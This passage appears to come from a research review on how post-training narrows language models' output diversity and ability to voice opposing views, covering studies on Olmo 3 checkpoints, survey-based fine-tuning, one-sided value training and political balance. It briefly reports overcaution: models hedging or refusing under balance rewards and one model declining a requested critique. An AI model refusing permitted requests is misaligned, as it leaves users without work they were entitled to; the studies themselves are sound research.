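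This is good evidence that a fall in variety between answers can make the loss look larger than it is, but the test could also miss real losses. GPT-4 judged both helpfulness and coverage. If it is biased toward the usual assistant style, it will rate unusual answers as unhelpful, and their disappearance will look harmless. The argument also doesn't extend easily to fiction, because one bedtime story can't have ten different plots the way one answer can set out four opinions about the minimum wage.

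Lake and colleagues tested only question answering in English, with models of up to seven billion parameters. They found no sign that tuning systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but they caution against assuming that models will handle diverse views well in high-stakes settings. They also note that a base model may lack some views from the start. Their comparison covers tuning as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of fairness data from that of helpfulness data.

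### Counting only usable outputs

Computer programs allow a stricter test, because a machine can check whether they work. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the form of the input but not what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result, and two valid programs counted as the same if they returned the same results.

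The researchers compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with versions tuned by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. All three kinds of tuning raised the variety of valid output above the base model's. Measures that ignored quality mostly showed less variety after tuning, especially in preference-tuned models. Preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models among valid programs, but their valid output was more varied overall because many more of their programs worked.

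The result for 100 story prompts was similar, but it is harder to interpret. A language model rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair on scales from 0 to 1, and the score for a pair was:

score = quality of story 1 × quality of story 2 × (1 − similarity)

Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.1, while the tuned model's have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.5. The score rises from 0.144 to 0.32, even though the tuned model's stories are much more alike. A user who wants a few good stories is better off with the tuned model. But the score doesn't measure whether the tuned model still writes the kinds of good story the base model sometimes wrote. Shypula and colleagues report no comparison of stories of equal quality.

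### Thirteen versions of one model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of variety through each stage of training. They tested 13 checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about values. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt from each checkpoint, using the same sampling settings.

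The checkpoints come from one base model and three lines of training:

- Think models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- Instruct models answer directly. They go through the same three stages, but their SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT.
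- RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. Reinforcement learning starts from the base model and uses rewards that a program can calculate.

The table shows how the average distance between embeddings changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
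| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's 38-point loss is measured from the base model, but its SFT started from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62 points. Training on the broader Instruct examples therefore raised variety by 24 points, and DPO then removed almost exactly that amount.

Karouzos and colleagues think the difference arises because a model that imitates two related teachers learns a narrower range of answers than one that imitates several. This is plausible, but the number of teachers isn't the only difference. The Instruct examples also leave out the reasoning and include requests to use software tools, and the model trained on them had already been through one round of SFT.

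The figures for DPO have a similar problem. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of stages because a single sequence cannot separate a stage's own effect from what it inherits from earlier stages. DPO removed only four points from Think, possibly because there was little left to remove.

The loss at the DPO stage also does not show that human majorities crowded out minority tastes. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's DPO data include 125,000 pairs in which an answer from a large Qwen model is automatically preferred to one from a very small Qwen model, and another 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. *Alignment Pretraining* used a smaller set of about 150,000 pairs. Such pairs teach a model to prefer competent answers in general, which is closer to helpfulness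 tuning than to a fairness intervention. However, the models that wrote and judged the answers had their own safety training and may have passed on some of its effects. No two of the 13 checkpoints differ only in their fairness data, so the study cannot measure what those data contributed.

The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models had changed very little. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One RL-Zero model did learn a great deal after longer training on programming. It solved 67% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, compared with about 2% for the base model. Its correct programs were more alike, with an average distance of 0.071 between them, compared with 0.123 for the base model.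 Its overall variety stayed high because its incorrect programs differed so much. The comparison is rough because the base model solved so few problems, but it suggests that successful reinforcement learning can narrow correct answers too.

### Varied wording, similar meaning

The distance between the Think model's answers fell by 78% on PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes many contested topics. Instruct ended at almost the same level. The effective number of different answers, based on embedding similarity, dropped from 4.6 to 1.6 in both lines. The distance between Think's summaries of news articles in one data set fell by a similar amount, 80%, so the loss on PRISM may reflect a general narrowing rather than a special effect on values.

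Wording, by contrast, became more varied. The share of distinct word sequences in Think's answers to PRISM prompts, adjusted for length, rose from 0.24 to 0.74. For stories it rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The tuned models used more varied language to write texts with more similar meanings. Some of the increase may be because untuned models often repeat phrases within a single text, which lowers their share of distinct sequences.

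Karouzos and colleagues also scored contradictions between answers, with values above 1 meaning that contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Instruct's answers had therefore moved towards agreement, while Think's still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed. The researchers could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different opinions or incoherence. The score is also a crude measure of opinion because it compares long answers by matching sentences according to their position.

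A GPT model judged the tuned models' answers to be much better than the base model's. On PRISM prompts, it preferred Think's answers 94% of the time and Instruct's 91%. For stories, it preferred both Think's and Instruct's 97% of the time, even though the effective number of stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. If the base model's answers were that much worse, some of their variety was probably worthless, as Lake and colleagues would expect, but the judge's ratings don't show how much.

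The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering was keeping Think's answers uniform. They inserted an empty block of reasoning so that the model answered immediately. On PRISM, the distance between answers barely rose, from 0.091 to 0.102. They concluded that the training had changed the model itself and that a different answer format could not restore its variety.

The results for summaries fit this conclusion less well. Without reasoning, the distance between summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got worse. A judge preferred 38% of them to the reference summary when the model reasoned first, but only 13% when it did not. The added variety may therefore have come largely from mistakes.

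### How much of the loss was errors?

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the removal of errors from narrowing among correct answers. They measured the average distance among all 16 answers to a prompt and then among the correct ones only. The share of the loss that comes from narrowing is:

narrowing share = fall in distance among correct answers / fall in distance among all answers

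On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, the distance among all answers fell by 0.202, from 0.291 for the base model to 0.089 for the final Think model. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.132, from 0.196 to 0.064. Narrowing among correct answers therefore accounts for 65% of the loss (0.132/0.202).

The paper gives 38% for this task. That is close to the share calculated from its averages for the removal of errors, so the two shares may be swapped. The table compares the reported shares with those calculated from the published averages for the final Think and Instruct models. The last HumanEval figure is for Instruct alone.

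| Task | Reported narrowing share | Share implied by the averages |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% | 91–95% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval | under 10% | about 10% |

In both sets of figures, the share depends heavily on the task. IFEval's instructions set conditions, such as a maximum length, that a text can meet in many ways. The base model already met them fairly often, so tuning had few errors to remove, and nearly all the lost variety was among acceptable answers. On HumanEval, almost all the base model's programs were wrong, and most of its variety was among these incorrect programs.

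The HumanEval figure is also the least reliable. The base model produced at least one correct program for only 14% of the problems, even with 16 attempts. Its variety among correct answers is therefore measured on a few problems, probably the easiest ones, while the tuned models' variety is measured on nearly all the problems. If easy problems have fewer distinct solutions, the comparison understates the narrowing.

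On the school mathematics problems, narrowing accounts for most of the fall in distance, but the loss was small. The effective number of correct answers fell only from 1.7 to 1.3 in the Think line, and few users would miss a slightly different way to reach the same result. On MBPP, the loss was larger when the researchers compared the structure of correct programs instead of their embeddings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between two programs fell from 0.93 to 0.59 for Think and to 0.69 for Instruct.

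Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuning sometimes removes errors and sometimes narrows the range of good answers. But their method needs an answer key, so they could not apply it to PRISM or to stories, where a loss of viewpoints or characters would matter most. The 78% fall on PRISM could reflect the loss of incoherent answers, reasonable opinions, or both. They acknowledge that their measures also cannot identify which views disappeared.

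*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that varied vocabulary or high entropy does not show that a model covers the views people hold. Testing coverage requires a record of those views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a benchmark of 60 questions (45 from PRISM) and opinions that people wrote in their own words. The benchmark groups these people by opinion and scores each answer by the share of groups it represents.

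The score depends on what counts as representing someone. Under the benchmark's original instructions, a language model judged whether one person would feel that the whole answer expressed their view, which often favoured answers that took a single side. The researchers changed the instructions so that an answer gets credit for each perspective it includes. A model that moved from answering "yes" and "no" to answering "both" would score higher under the new instructions but might score lower under the original ones. Applying both versions to the answers of all the Olmo 3 checkpoints would help show which opinions each stage removed, but it would miss views that nobody in the original group expressed.

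### Convergence in the base model

Tuning may also expose preferences that a base model already has. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) began by collecting 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from *Artificial Hivemind*, using two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, a family of tuned Llama models. Answers were already very similar after SFT, with an average embedding similarity above 0.7 for most questions, and later stages increased the similarity only modestly.

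This seems to conflict with the 23 points that Olmo 3 Instruct lost at DPO, but part of the difference may come from scale. If similarity rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the distance falls from 0.20 to 0.15, a loss of a quarter of the remaining variety. The two studies also used different questions, embeddings and temperatures.

To find out where the similarity came from, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics, which were time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The trained model still had a favourite image for four of the five topics. The researchers then repeated the training with one added metaphor for each topic:

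- When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors.
- When it used the sixth most common image, the image appeared in 1% to 12%.
- When it used an implausible image from food, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not pick it up and usually kept its old favourite.

They conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up weakens the claim that SFT can't introduce it. The model learned to use a food metaphor for time from only five to seven copies, which made up less than 1% of a small data set. Real SFT data can repeat phrases the teacher model uses often thousands of times, so it could well introduce new habits.

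The evidence from untuned models is stronger. Three base models completed sentences that began with phrases such as "time is". With a plain introduction, their metaphors were varied and sometimes odd. When the introduction began with "Sure! Happy to help", Llama called time a river in 87% of its metaphors, while Olmo called it a thief in 85% and Qwen in 76%. Metaphors for other topics converged less. For nostalgia, the most common image appeared in only 16% to 31% of metaphors.

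Lake and colleagues found something similar in 2024. They gave base models examples of an assistant's answers and a summary of the answer they wanted. The best of five attempts was about as similar to the assistant's answer as two of the assistant's own answers were to each other. A close match was easier to get because the summary included much of the content and the researchers compared a best attempt with an average. Still, the result supports the view that an assistant's way of answering is already present in the base model.

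If a friendly opening line is enough to make an untuned model repeat itself, fairness data and preference tuning cannot be the direct cause of that repetition. They could be an indirect cause, because a newer model's original training data may include text written by earlier assistants. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen needed less prompting to converge because it was trained on more of this text.

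Tuning still matters even though the base model already had the preference. The plain prompt produced varied metaphors, but after tuning a user no longer gets that variety by default. This fits the mathematics of preference tuning, in which an answer's final probability depends on its initial probability. However, metaphors for time reveal little about opinions or portrayals of people, and the training tests used only one base model.

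### When fine-tuning adds variety

Fortier and colleagues infer that more diverse SFT data may not solve the problem. Results from September 2026 by Skobelev and colleagues, who trained models on people's answers to social surveys, suggest that it can, at least when there are enough data. Skobelev's team also worked out mathematically why SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model.

They start from the chance that two independent answers to a question match. If p is the share of people who give each answer and q is the model's probability for it, this chance is Σp² for people and Σq² for the model. Writing b for the model's error on each answer, q − p, gives:

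Σq² − Σp² = Σb² + 2Σpb

The first term on the right is never negative, so any error pushes the model towards repetition through this term. The second term can be positive or negative. Suppose 60% of people answer yes and 40% answer no. A model that says yes 90% of the time has errors of +0.3 and −0.3, which give 0.18 + 0.12, or 0.30, so its answers match each other more often than people's do. A model that says yes half the time has errors of −0.1 and +0.1, which give 0.02 − 0.04, or −0.02, so its answers are slightly more varied than people's. Repeated training runs add a term for random differences between the resulting models, which also increases repetition.

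Skobelev and colleagues then proved a limit on the size of the gap:

|Σq² − Σp²| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

SFT reduces the divergence on the right. If SFT brings the model close enough to the people in its training data, the model must become about as varied as they are.

Training on about 3,000 survey answers was enough to bring all four models within 10% of the human matching rate. Training on fewer could make a model more repetitive. Early in training, the model that began closest to the human rate on an American survey became so repetitive that its answers matched 2.2 times as often as people's, and it recovered only with more data.

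The matching rate alone does not show that a model expresses the right views. In the example above, a model that says yes 40% of the time has the same matching rate as the people, 60% of whom said yes. The surveys also offered fixed answers, so the experiment did not test whether the models would express a range of opinions in their own words.

These results fit the explanation that the choice of teachers affected how much variety Olmo 3 lost at SFT. But Karouzos and colleagues doubt that better SFT data alone would make the final models more varied, because both lines ended with about the same amount of variety. In the Instruct line, DPO removed the variety that SFT had restored. Skobelev and colleagues stopped after SFT, so nobody knows whether variety learned from thousands of people would survive the preference tuning that usually follows.

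## Training a model towards one side of a value dispute

A model that gives the same answer every time by default may still give a different one when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training can damage that ability too. They trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, then told them to answer from the other side.

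### Six disputes, two directions

The questions came from CDEval, a benchmark of 2,953 everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. One is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The benchmark covers six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures, such as individualism versus collectivism and whether people accept unequal authority.

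Dierking and colleagues trained twelve copies of each model, one towards each end of each dimension. They trained each copy only on multiple-choice questions about its own dimension, always favouring the same side. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, and tried RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. For testing, they held back every question about work or family and a third of the rest, 1,536 in all.

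They took three measurements:

- the default, which is the share of questions on which the model prefers the trained side when the prompt names no view;
- steerability, the share on which it picks the requested answer both when told to follow one side and when told to follow the other;
- recognition, the share on which it can say which answer fits a description of each side.

The steering prompt stated a principle and told the model to put it above every other consideration, so vague instructions cannot explain a failure.

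### How quickly the other side disappeared

Before training, Llama followed both instructions on 88% of the questions and recognized both sides' answers on 76%. After three passes through the SFT data, these figures fell to 0.9% and 11%, and the model chose the trained side by default on 100% of the questions. The same thing happened in all twelve copies, including those that originally defaulted to the opposite side.

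The results were almost identical for work and family, which the training questions did not cover. On both subjects, the default was 99% and steerability was 1%. The copies had therefore learned a general preference for one side of a value.

The loss was slower and smaller when the models answered in their own words. The researchers removed the answer options, asked for a few sentences, and had GPT-5.6 Luna rate the position each answer took from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. The table shows the averages for Llama.

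| Training updates | Steerability, multiple choice | Default in own words (7 = trained side) | Told to take the other side, in own words (7 = other side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

After 48 updates, the model failed most of the multiple-choice tests but could still argue for the other side nearly as well as before. By the end of training, its arguments for that side were noticeably weaker, though on average they still favored it. GPT-4.1 mini kept its ability to argue for the other side through most of its training and lost some only at the last two checkpoints. Multiple-choice tests alone would therefore overstate the loss for users, who usually ask for prose.

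### The strength of the training signal

In the RLHF and DPO runs, Dierking and colleagues also varied β, the weight of the penalty in the preference-tuning formula. (Their β is the inverse of this weight, so the values here are converted.) With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting. Steerability stayed above 80% with a weight of 2 but fell below 25% with a weight of 0.05, which is within the range developers usually choose. With a strong enough penalty, then, a model's default can narrow almost completely while most of its reachable range remains.

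The RLHF results are harder to interpret. Llama chose the trained side by default on 57% of questions with a penalty weight of 0.1 and on 92% with a weight of 0.001. In multiple-choice tests, steerability fell faster with weaker penalties, as expected. But in free text, models told which side to take scored higher with the weakest penalty (5.38) than with a weight of 0.1 (4.31).

Dierking and colleagues conclude that the free-text loss follows the length of training rather than the weight of the penalty. General damage to the models may explain some of this loss. When models trained with a penalty weight of 0.1 were asked to reply with A or B, they gave the two letters a combined probability of only 13%. The judge also rejected 31% of their free-text answers as malformed.

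The researchers also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions. With the weakest penalty, the default still ended at 93%, about the same as with unanimous raters. The reward models had learned to score the majority's side higher on nearly every question, including most of those with reversed answers. When they reversed 45% of the answers instead, the default reached 70%.

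This shows how a reward model's errors can enlarge a majority's advantage before preference tuning starts. However, each question had only one label, so the minority appeared as a set of exceptional questions. Real raters who disagree about the same question might give the reward model clearer evidence of the dispute.

### "Can't" and "won't"

A model that doesn't follow an instruction to take the other side may be unable to tell which answer that side would give, or it may identify that answer but not choose it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and use the recognition questions to tell them apart. Recognition also failed on most questions where steering failed, so they attribute only a small share of the loss to "won't".

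"Can't" may be too strong for the rest. Both tests ask the model to choose between the same two answers, after training that taught it to choose one kind every time. A model that guessed separately for each description would pass the recognition test on about 25% of questions. Llama passed on 11%, which suggests that it often chose the trained side's answer regardless of what the prompt asked. The free-text results are also evidence against a complete loss of knowledge, because a model needs some idea of the other side's position to argue for it.

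A second experiment further weakens the link between recognizing each group's answers and being steerable towards them. It used 719 political questions from Pew surveys on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. Before training, Llama recognized both groups' answers on 13% of the held-out questions but followed both steering instructions on 46%. After one-sided SFT, recognition rose to 33% while steerability fell to 31%.

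### Training on recognition questions

The first repair was to continue training the one-sided Llama copies only on recognition questions, where the model picks the answer that fits a stated principle but is never told to adopt that principle. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models' default answers stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. In free text, the models followed instructions to take either side slightly better than the original model had, averaging 6.63 compared with 6.28.

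A developer could therefore keep a chosen default and still restore the model's ability to give the other side's answers. The recovery was quick and extended to work and family questions, which also suggests that the earlier training had made those answers hard to elicit rather than erasing them.

The repair had side effects. Across the twelve copies, 13% of the free-text answers were malformed, and in one copy 79% were. Another copy lost its trained default, which fell to 35%. The recognition and steering prompts are also worded similarly, so some of the gain may come from practice with that kind of prompt. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability.

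### Setting how often each view appears

The second repair, stance-distribution matching, changes the default itself. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, and training seeks the highest reward while keeping the model's answers close to those shares. Let v be the shares of the views in the model's answers and q the developer's target. With the other symbols as in the formula for preference tuning, the objective is:

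objective = average of r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) − γ KL(v ‖ q)

The last term penalizes distance from the target, and γ sets its weight. If u(s) is the share of view s after ordinary preference tuning, the best possible share under the new objective is proportional to:

u(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a, where a = γ / (β + γ)

In the earlier example, 40% of raters preferred the phrase "an autistic person", but ordinary tuning reduced its use from half of a model's introductions to about 2%. Suppose the developer treats the two phrases as the two views and sets a target of 40% for this one. The phrase then appears in about 10% of introductions if γ equals β, and in about 32% if γ is nine times β.

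Dierking and colleagues proved that a view with a positive target never disappears merely because reward pressure grows, as long as γ stays fixed. They also proved that the new term leaves the mix of answers within each view unchanged. So if ordinary tuning has reduced the case for collectivism to one stock argument, the model will make that argument more often but won't recover the others.

The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a language model rates the stance of each from 1 to 7. The program uses recent ratings to estimate how often each view appears, then adds ln(target share / current share) to the reward of each answer expressing that view. If a view has a target of 50% but appears in 20% of answers, each answer that expresses it gains about 0.92. If it appears in 80%, each loses about 0.47.

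The researchers tested this kind of training in two runs on a version of Llama 3. The first rewarded answers that favoured competitive achievement and set a target for views on authority. The model's default preference for achievement rose from 43% to 97%, while its divergence from the authority target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The second run rewarded answers that favoured indulgence over restraint and set a target for views on individualism. Divergence from that target fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both values and the two goals conflicted.

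Dierking and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and leave open whether the method preserves steerability. Training a model to match a distribution can also damage its other abilities. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, training a small Llama model to match the spread of Americans' survey answers reduced its average distance from those answers on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13, but also lowered its accuracy on a general knowledge test.

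### Who would choose the shares

The developer has to choose a target share for each view, and the method works equally well for any choice. One option is to copy the shares found in a population, but an American company with users in India and Nigeria would have to decide whose opinions to count. Equal shares would avoid that question but over-represent rare views. The developer also has to decide which views to include, because training will push out any view with a target of zero.

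The targets in both runs split the answers evenly between the two sides and gave no share to the neutral position, so the training discouraged balanced answers. That was reasonable for an experiment, but anyone training a public assistant this way would need to justify it. Dierking and colleagues treat the choice of values as a separate, normative problem.

Another choice is whether the target applies to each question or to all of them together. The researchers pooled the ratings across questions, which they consider more natural than making the model change its stance whenever someone repeats a request. But a model could meet a pooled target by always recommending individualism at work and collectivism in the family, and anyone who asked about work would then get only one side.

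### What this implies for fairness training

The experiments isolate the effect of one-sided training well, because the copies of a model differed only in the side, dimension, method or strength of training. However, they did not test debiasing, since the training data contained no stereotypes to remove and both sides of every question were acceptable. Any conclusion about fairness training is therefore an inference from these results.

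The inference that fairness training narrows what a model can express is strongest when the data consistently favour one side of a real dispute. If raters always prefer answers that support affirmative action, the model could get worse at arguing against it, even when asked. The inference is much weaker for data that teach a model not to insult people, because an insult is not a reasonable position in a dispute.

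Commercial training also differs from these runs in ways that could preserve a model's ability to express the other side. Developers mix fairness examples with many thousands of ordinary requests, some of which ask for a particular viewpoint, whereas each copy here trained on a single dispute. Dierking and colleagues say they did not intend their setup to represent deployed models. They also ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

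### Learning about cultures from survey answers

Training on many people's values can have a similar effect, even when the aim is to represent more cultures. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Each model then answered as a described person, such as a married woman of a certain age, class and education in Nigeria. The researchers measured how closely the models' answers agreed with those of the real respondents. They also measured diversity, defined as the average disagreement between simulated people from different countries.

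Agreement rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 before training to below 11 in every tuned model, compared with 37.9 for people. People gave an average of 3.61 different answers to a question, while the tuned models gave between 1.06 and 1.71.

The two results are compatible because a model can raise its average agreement by ignoring minorities. Suppose 60% of a group answers yes and 40% no, and the descriptions don't show who would give which answer. A model that always answers yes agrees with 60% of the group, while one that answers yes 60% of the time represents the group better but agrees with only 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²).

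Some of the tuned models' answers did not match the majority's. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models always answered "Do not trust very much". For one Nigerian persona, agreement fell in every model family, most sharply in a Qwen model, from 51.5 to 37.6. A single persona can't show how Nigerians fare in general, but it does show that agreement can fall sharply for some people while the average rises.

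These findings seem to conflict with those of Skobelev and colleagues, who used SFT on survey answers to bring models close to human variety. The difference might come from how answers are drawn, since a model that always gives its most probable answer repeats the majority's choice even if its probabilities match the population's exactly. Lack of data is unlikely to be the reason, because Zhang and colleagues had 20 people per country answer 31 questions, which gave about 8,700 answers. Their study shows only that an attempt at better cultural representation can itself reduce variety, since the training did not cover general helpfulness or the removal of stereotypes.

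### Helpfulness data and compassion for animals

Helpfulness data can also make a model express a value less often, even if the data contains no arguments against that value. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started from a Llama 3.1 model trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general assistance and a second copy on 5,000 programming examples, with otherwise identical settings. A language model scored the two copies' answers to 30 English questions for concern about animals.

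The score was 60.2% before this training, 35.7% after the helpfulness examples and 65.2% after the programming ones. In one question, a farmer asks how to manage wild horses that are damaging the land. The helpfulness-trained model explained how to organize a cull and what it would cost. The programming-trained model also presented culling as an option, but mentioned the ethical problems and described fertility control and adoption.

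Programming data preserved the value only under SFT. When Seawell and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the score fell to 15.4% with helpfulness prompts and to 30.3% with programming prompts. These two runs also used different reward models, so the type of prompt may not explain the gap.

The SFT comparison links the loss to one helpfulness data set rather than to fairness or safety training, but that data set has known problems, such as badly written answers. The model's score on control questions that did not measure compassion also fell from 56% to 22%, so it may have become worse at answering in general. A second benchmark, on broader moral reasoning, gave inconsistent results. The programming-trained model led by 25.5 points in one run on the benchmark's 67 English questions and by 2.8 points in another.

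The test also measured only what the models mentioned without being asked. A user who asked the helpfulness-trained model for the animals' point of view might still have received a good answer. Dierking and colleagues' steering test could check this.

### Do even-handed answers preserve the range of views?

On political questions, post-training often replaces one-sided text with a survey of opinions. Tam (*The Neutral Mask*, 2026) gave 84 sentence openings to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model completed openings about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in each organization's own voice, using "we" for the ACLU. The tuned model described each organization and listed its positions. The base model also called access to abortion a right, while the tuned model gave arguments for and against.

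Tam also examined the models' internal representations. She had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the tuned model's representations that separates Republican from Democratic text. The 84 prompts spanned a range of 1.75 along this direction in the base model and 0.40 in the tuned model. When she strengthened features associated with partisan arguments, the base model's text became partisan but the tuned model's stayed balanced.

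Tam concludes that tuning cut the link between the partisan structure and the output but left the structure in place. "Cut" is probably too strong, because in her earlier work, pushing the same tuned model along the whole direction made it write partisan text. The two ranges are also only roughly comparable, since the direction came from the tuned model. The comparison covers one model and its entire post-training, so it doesn't show whether fairness data or helpfulness data caused the change. Tam did not ask the tuned model to argue for one side, so the results mainly describe its default behavior.

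As Lake and colleagues argued, presenting several views in one answer can replace variety between answers. But the answer may mention a view without stating it as its supporters would. *Polistemics* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Qwen models on the positions of German parties. Under normal conditions, the models scored between 94% and 99% for even-handedness. How much they sanitized a position varied more between parties, particularly for the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. An answer can therefore include every party's position and still soften some of them.

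Asking each side whether it approves of an answer is a more direct test. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study of American users, found that approval was less than 10% lower for balanced answers than for answers written for one side. But average approval from either side rarely exceeded 0.70, and the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal. The study is good evidence that both main camps can accept a balanced answer, but it does not show that the answer covers other views, such as libertarian or socialist ones.

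One way to check whether a model can still express a range of views is to ask it for one side at a time. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to praise and criticize paired subjects such as socialism and capitalism. One judge scored how helpfully the model carried out each request, and another scored whether it treated the two subjects alike. Seven leading models scored between 64% and 88% on helpfulness but between 25% and 47% on equal treatment. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, offering to criticize specific doctrines and movements instead. Fairness training may have caused that difference, but a test of finished models can't show whether it did.

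Phan and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to treat both sides alike. They report that rewarding balance alone pushes a model towards hedging, refusals and both-sides answers, because a model that refuses everyone treats both sides equally. They therefore multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness, so that an empty answer received no reward. Equal treatment rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%, and the model became more willing to argue for the side a user requested. A language model judged both scores, and the researchers decided which subjects count as counterparts.

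More partisan variety in the training data does not produce this result by itself. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on articles with four political slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked it for answers from opposing political perspectives, and a judge rated 49.8% of the pairs even-handed, down from 82.0% before the training. The figure was 64.8% when each training prompt named the slant of its article and the test prompt asked for an unbiased one. The labels apparently helped the model adopt a slant on request instead of by habit, though they recovered less than half of the loss. The original model also refused more often, in 8.7% of cases compared with 0.5% for the model trained with labels.

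## Variation among simulated people

A model that can argue for either side of a dispute may still make everyone on one side sound alike. This matters to researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents, and to readers of stories in which every member of a group has the same personality. A model may also stop producing hostile stereotypes about a group but tell the same flattering story about every member.

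### Separating individuals from noise

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested whether models can simulate a population whose members differ from one another as real people do. It used five pairs of open seven-billion-parameter models. In each pair, one model had gone through preference tuning and the other generally had not.

The researchers created the simulated people in two ways, by raising the temperature to 1.5 or 2 and by putting a different text before the question for each person. Some of these texts were personas, which told the model to be someone of a certain race, gender, home town, age and job. Others were random Wikipedia sentences, with their words either in order or shuffled. These served as controls to test whether any change to the prompt has the same effect as describing a person.

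In the first task, the model named the colour it most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each simulated person answered twice, as the human participants in an earlier study had done, so that variation within a person could be separated from variation between people. Suppose half of a population always links "fame" with gold and the other half with red, and the two colours are 40 units apart on a scale of perceived difference. Each person's two answers are 0 apart, while answers from two different people are 20 apart on average. If instead nobody has a stable association and everyone picks gold or red at random each time, both averages are 20.

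The score for a word is based on the gap between the two kinds of variation:

score = average over people of |variation within the person − variation between people| / √2

The first population scores 20/√2, or about 14. Human participants averaged 15.82 across all the words. But the published formula measures the gap for each person before averaging, so random noise can raise the score. Someone who answers at random gives two colours that are either 0 or 40 apart, and both distances differ by 20 from the variation between people. The second population therefore also scores about 14. A low score is still good evidence that the simulated people are alike.

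The second task was to make comparisons among ten common animals and among ten American politicians, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among human participants, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

### What preference tuning changed

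No model matched the human score on colours. People's answers varied for abstract words, while the models tended to choose a few conventional colours, such as green for jealousy and gold for fame. For "skin", however, some models gave a wider range of tones than the human participants, who mostly chose lighter ones.

Preference-tuned models scored 0.495 points lower on average than their counterparts without it. This difference is about 3% of the human score, so preference tuning probably explains little of the gap between models and people. On the comparison task, preference tuning lowered the probability of more than one concept by about eight percentage points. A few models without preference tuning reached the human level on that task.

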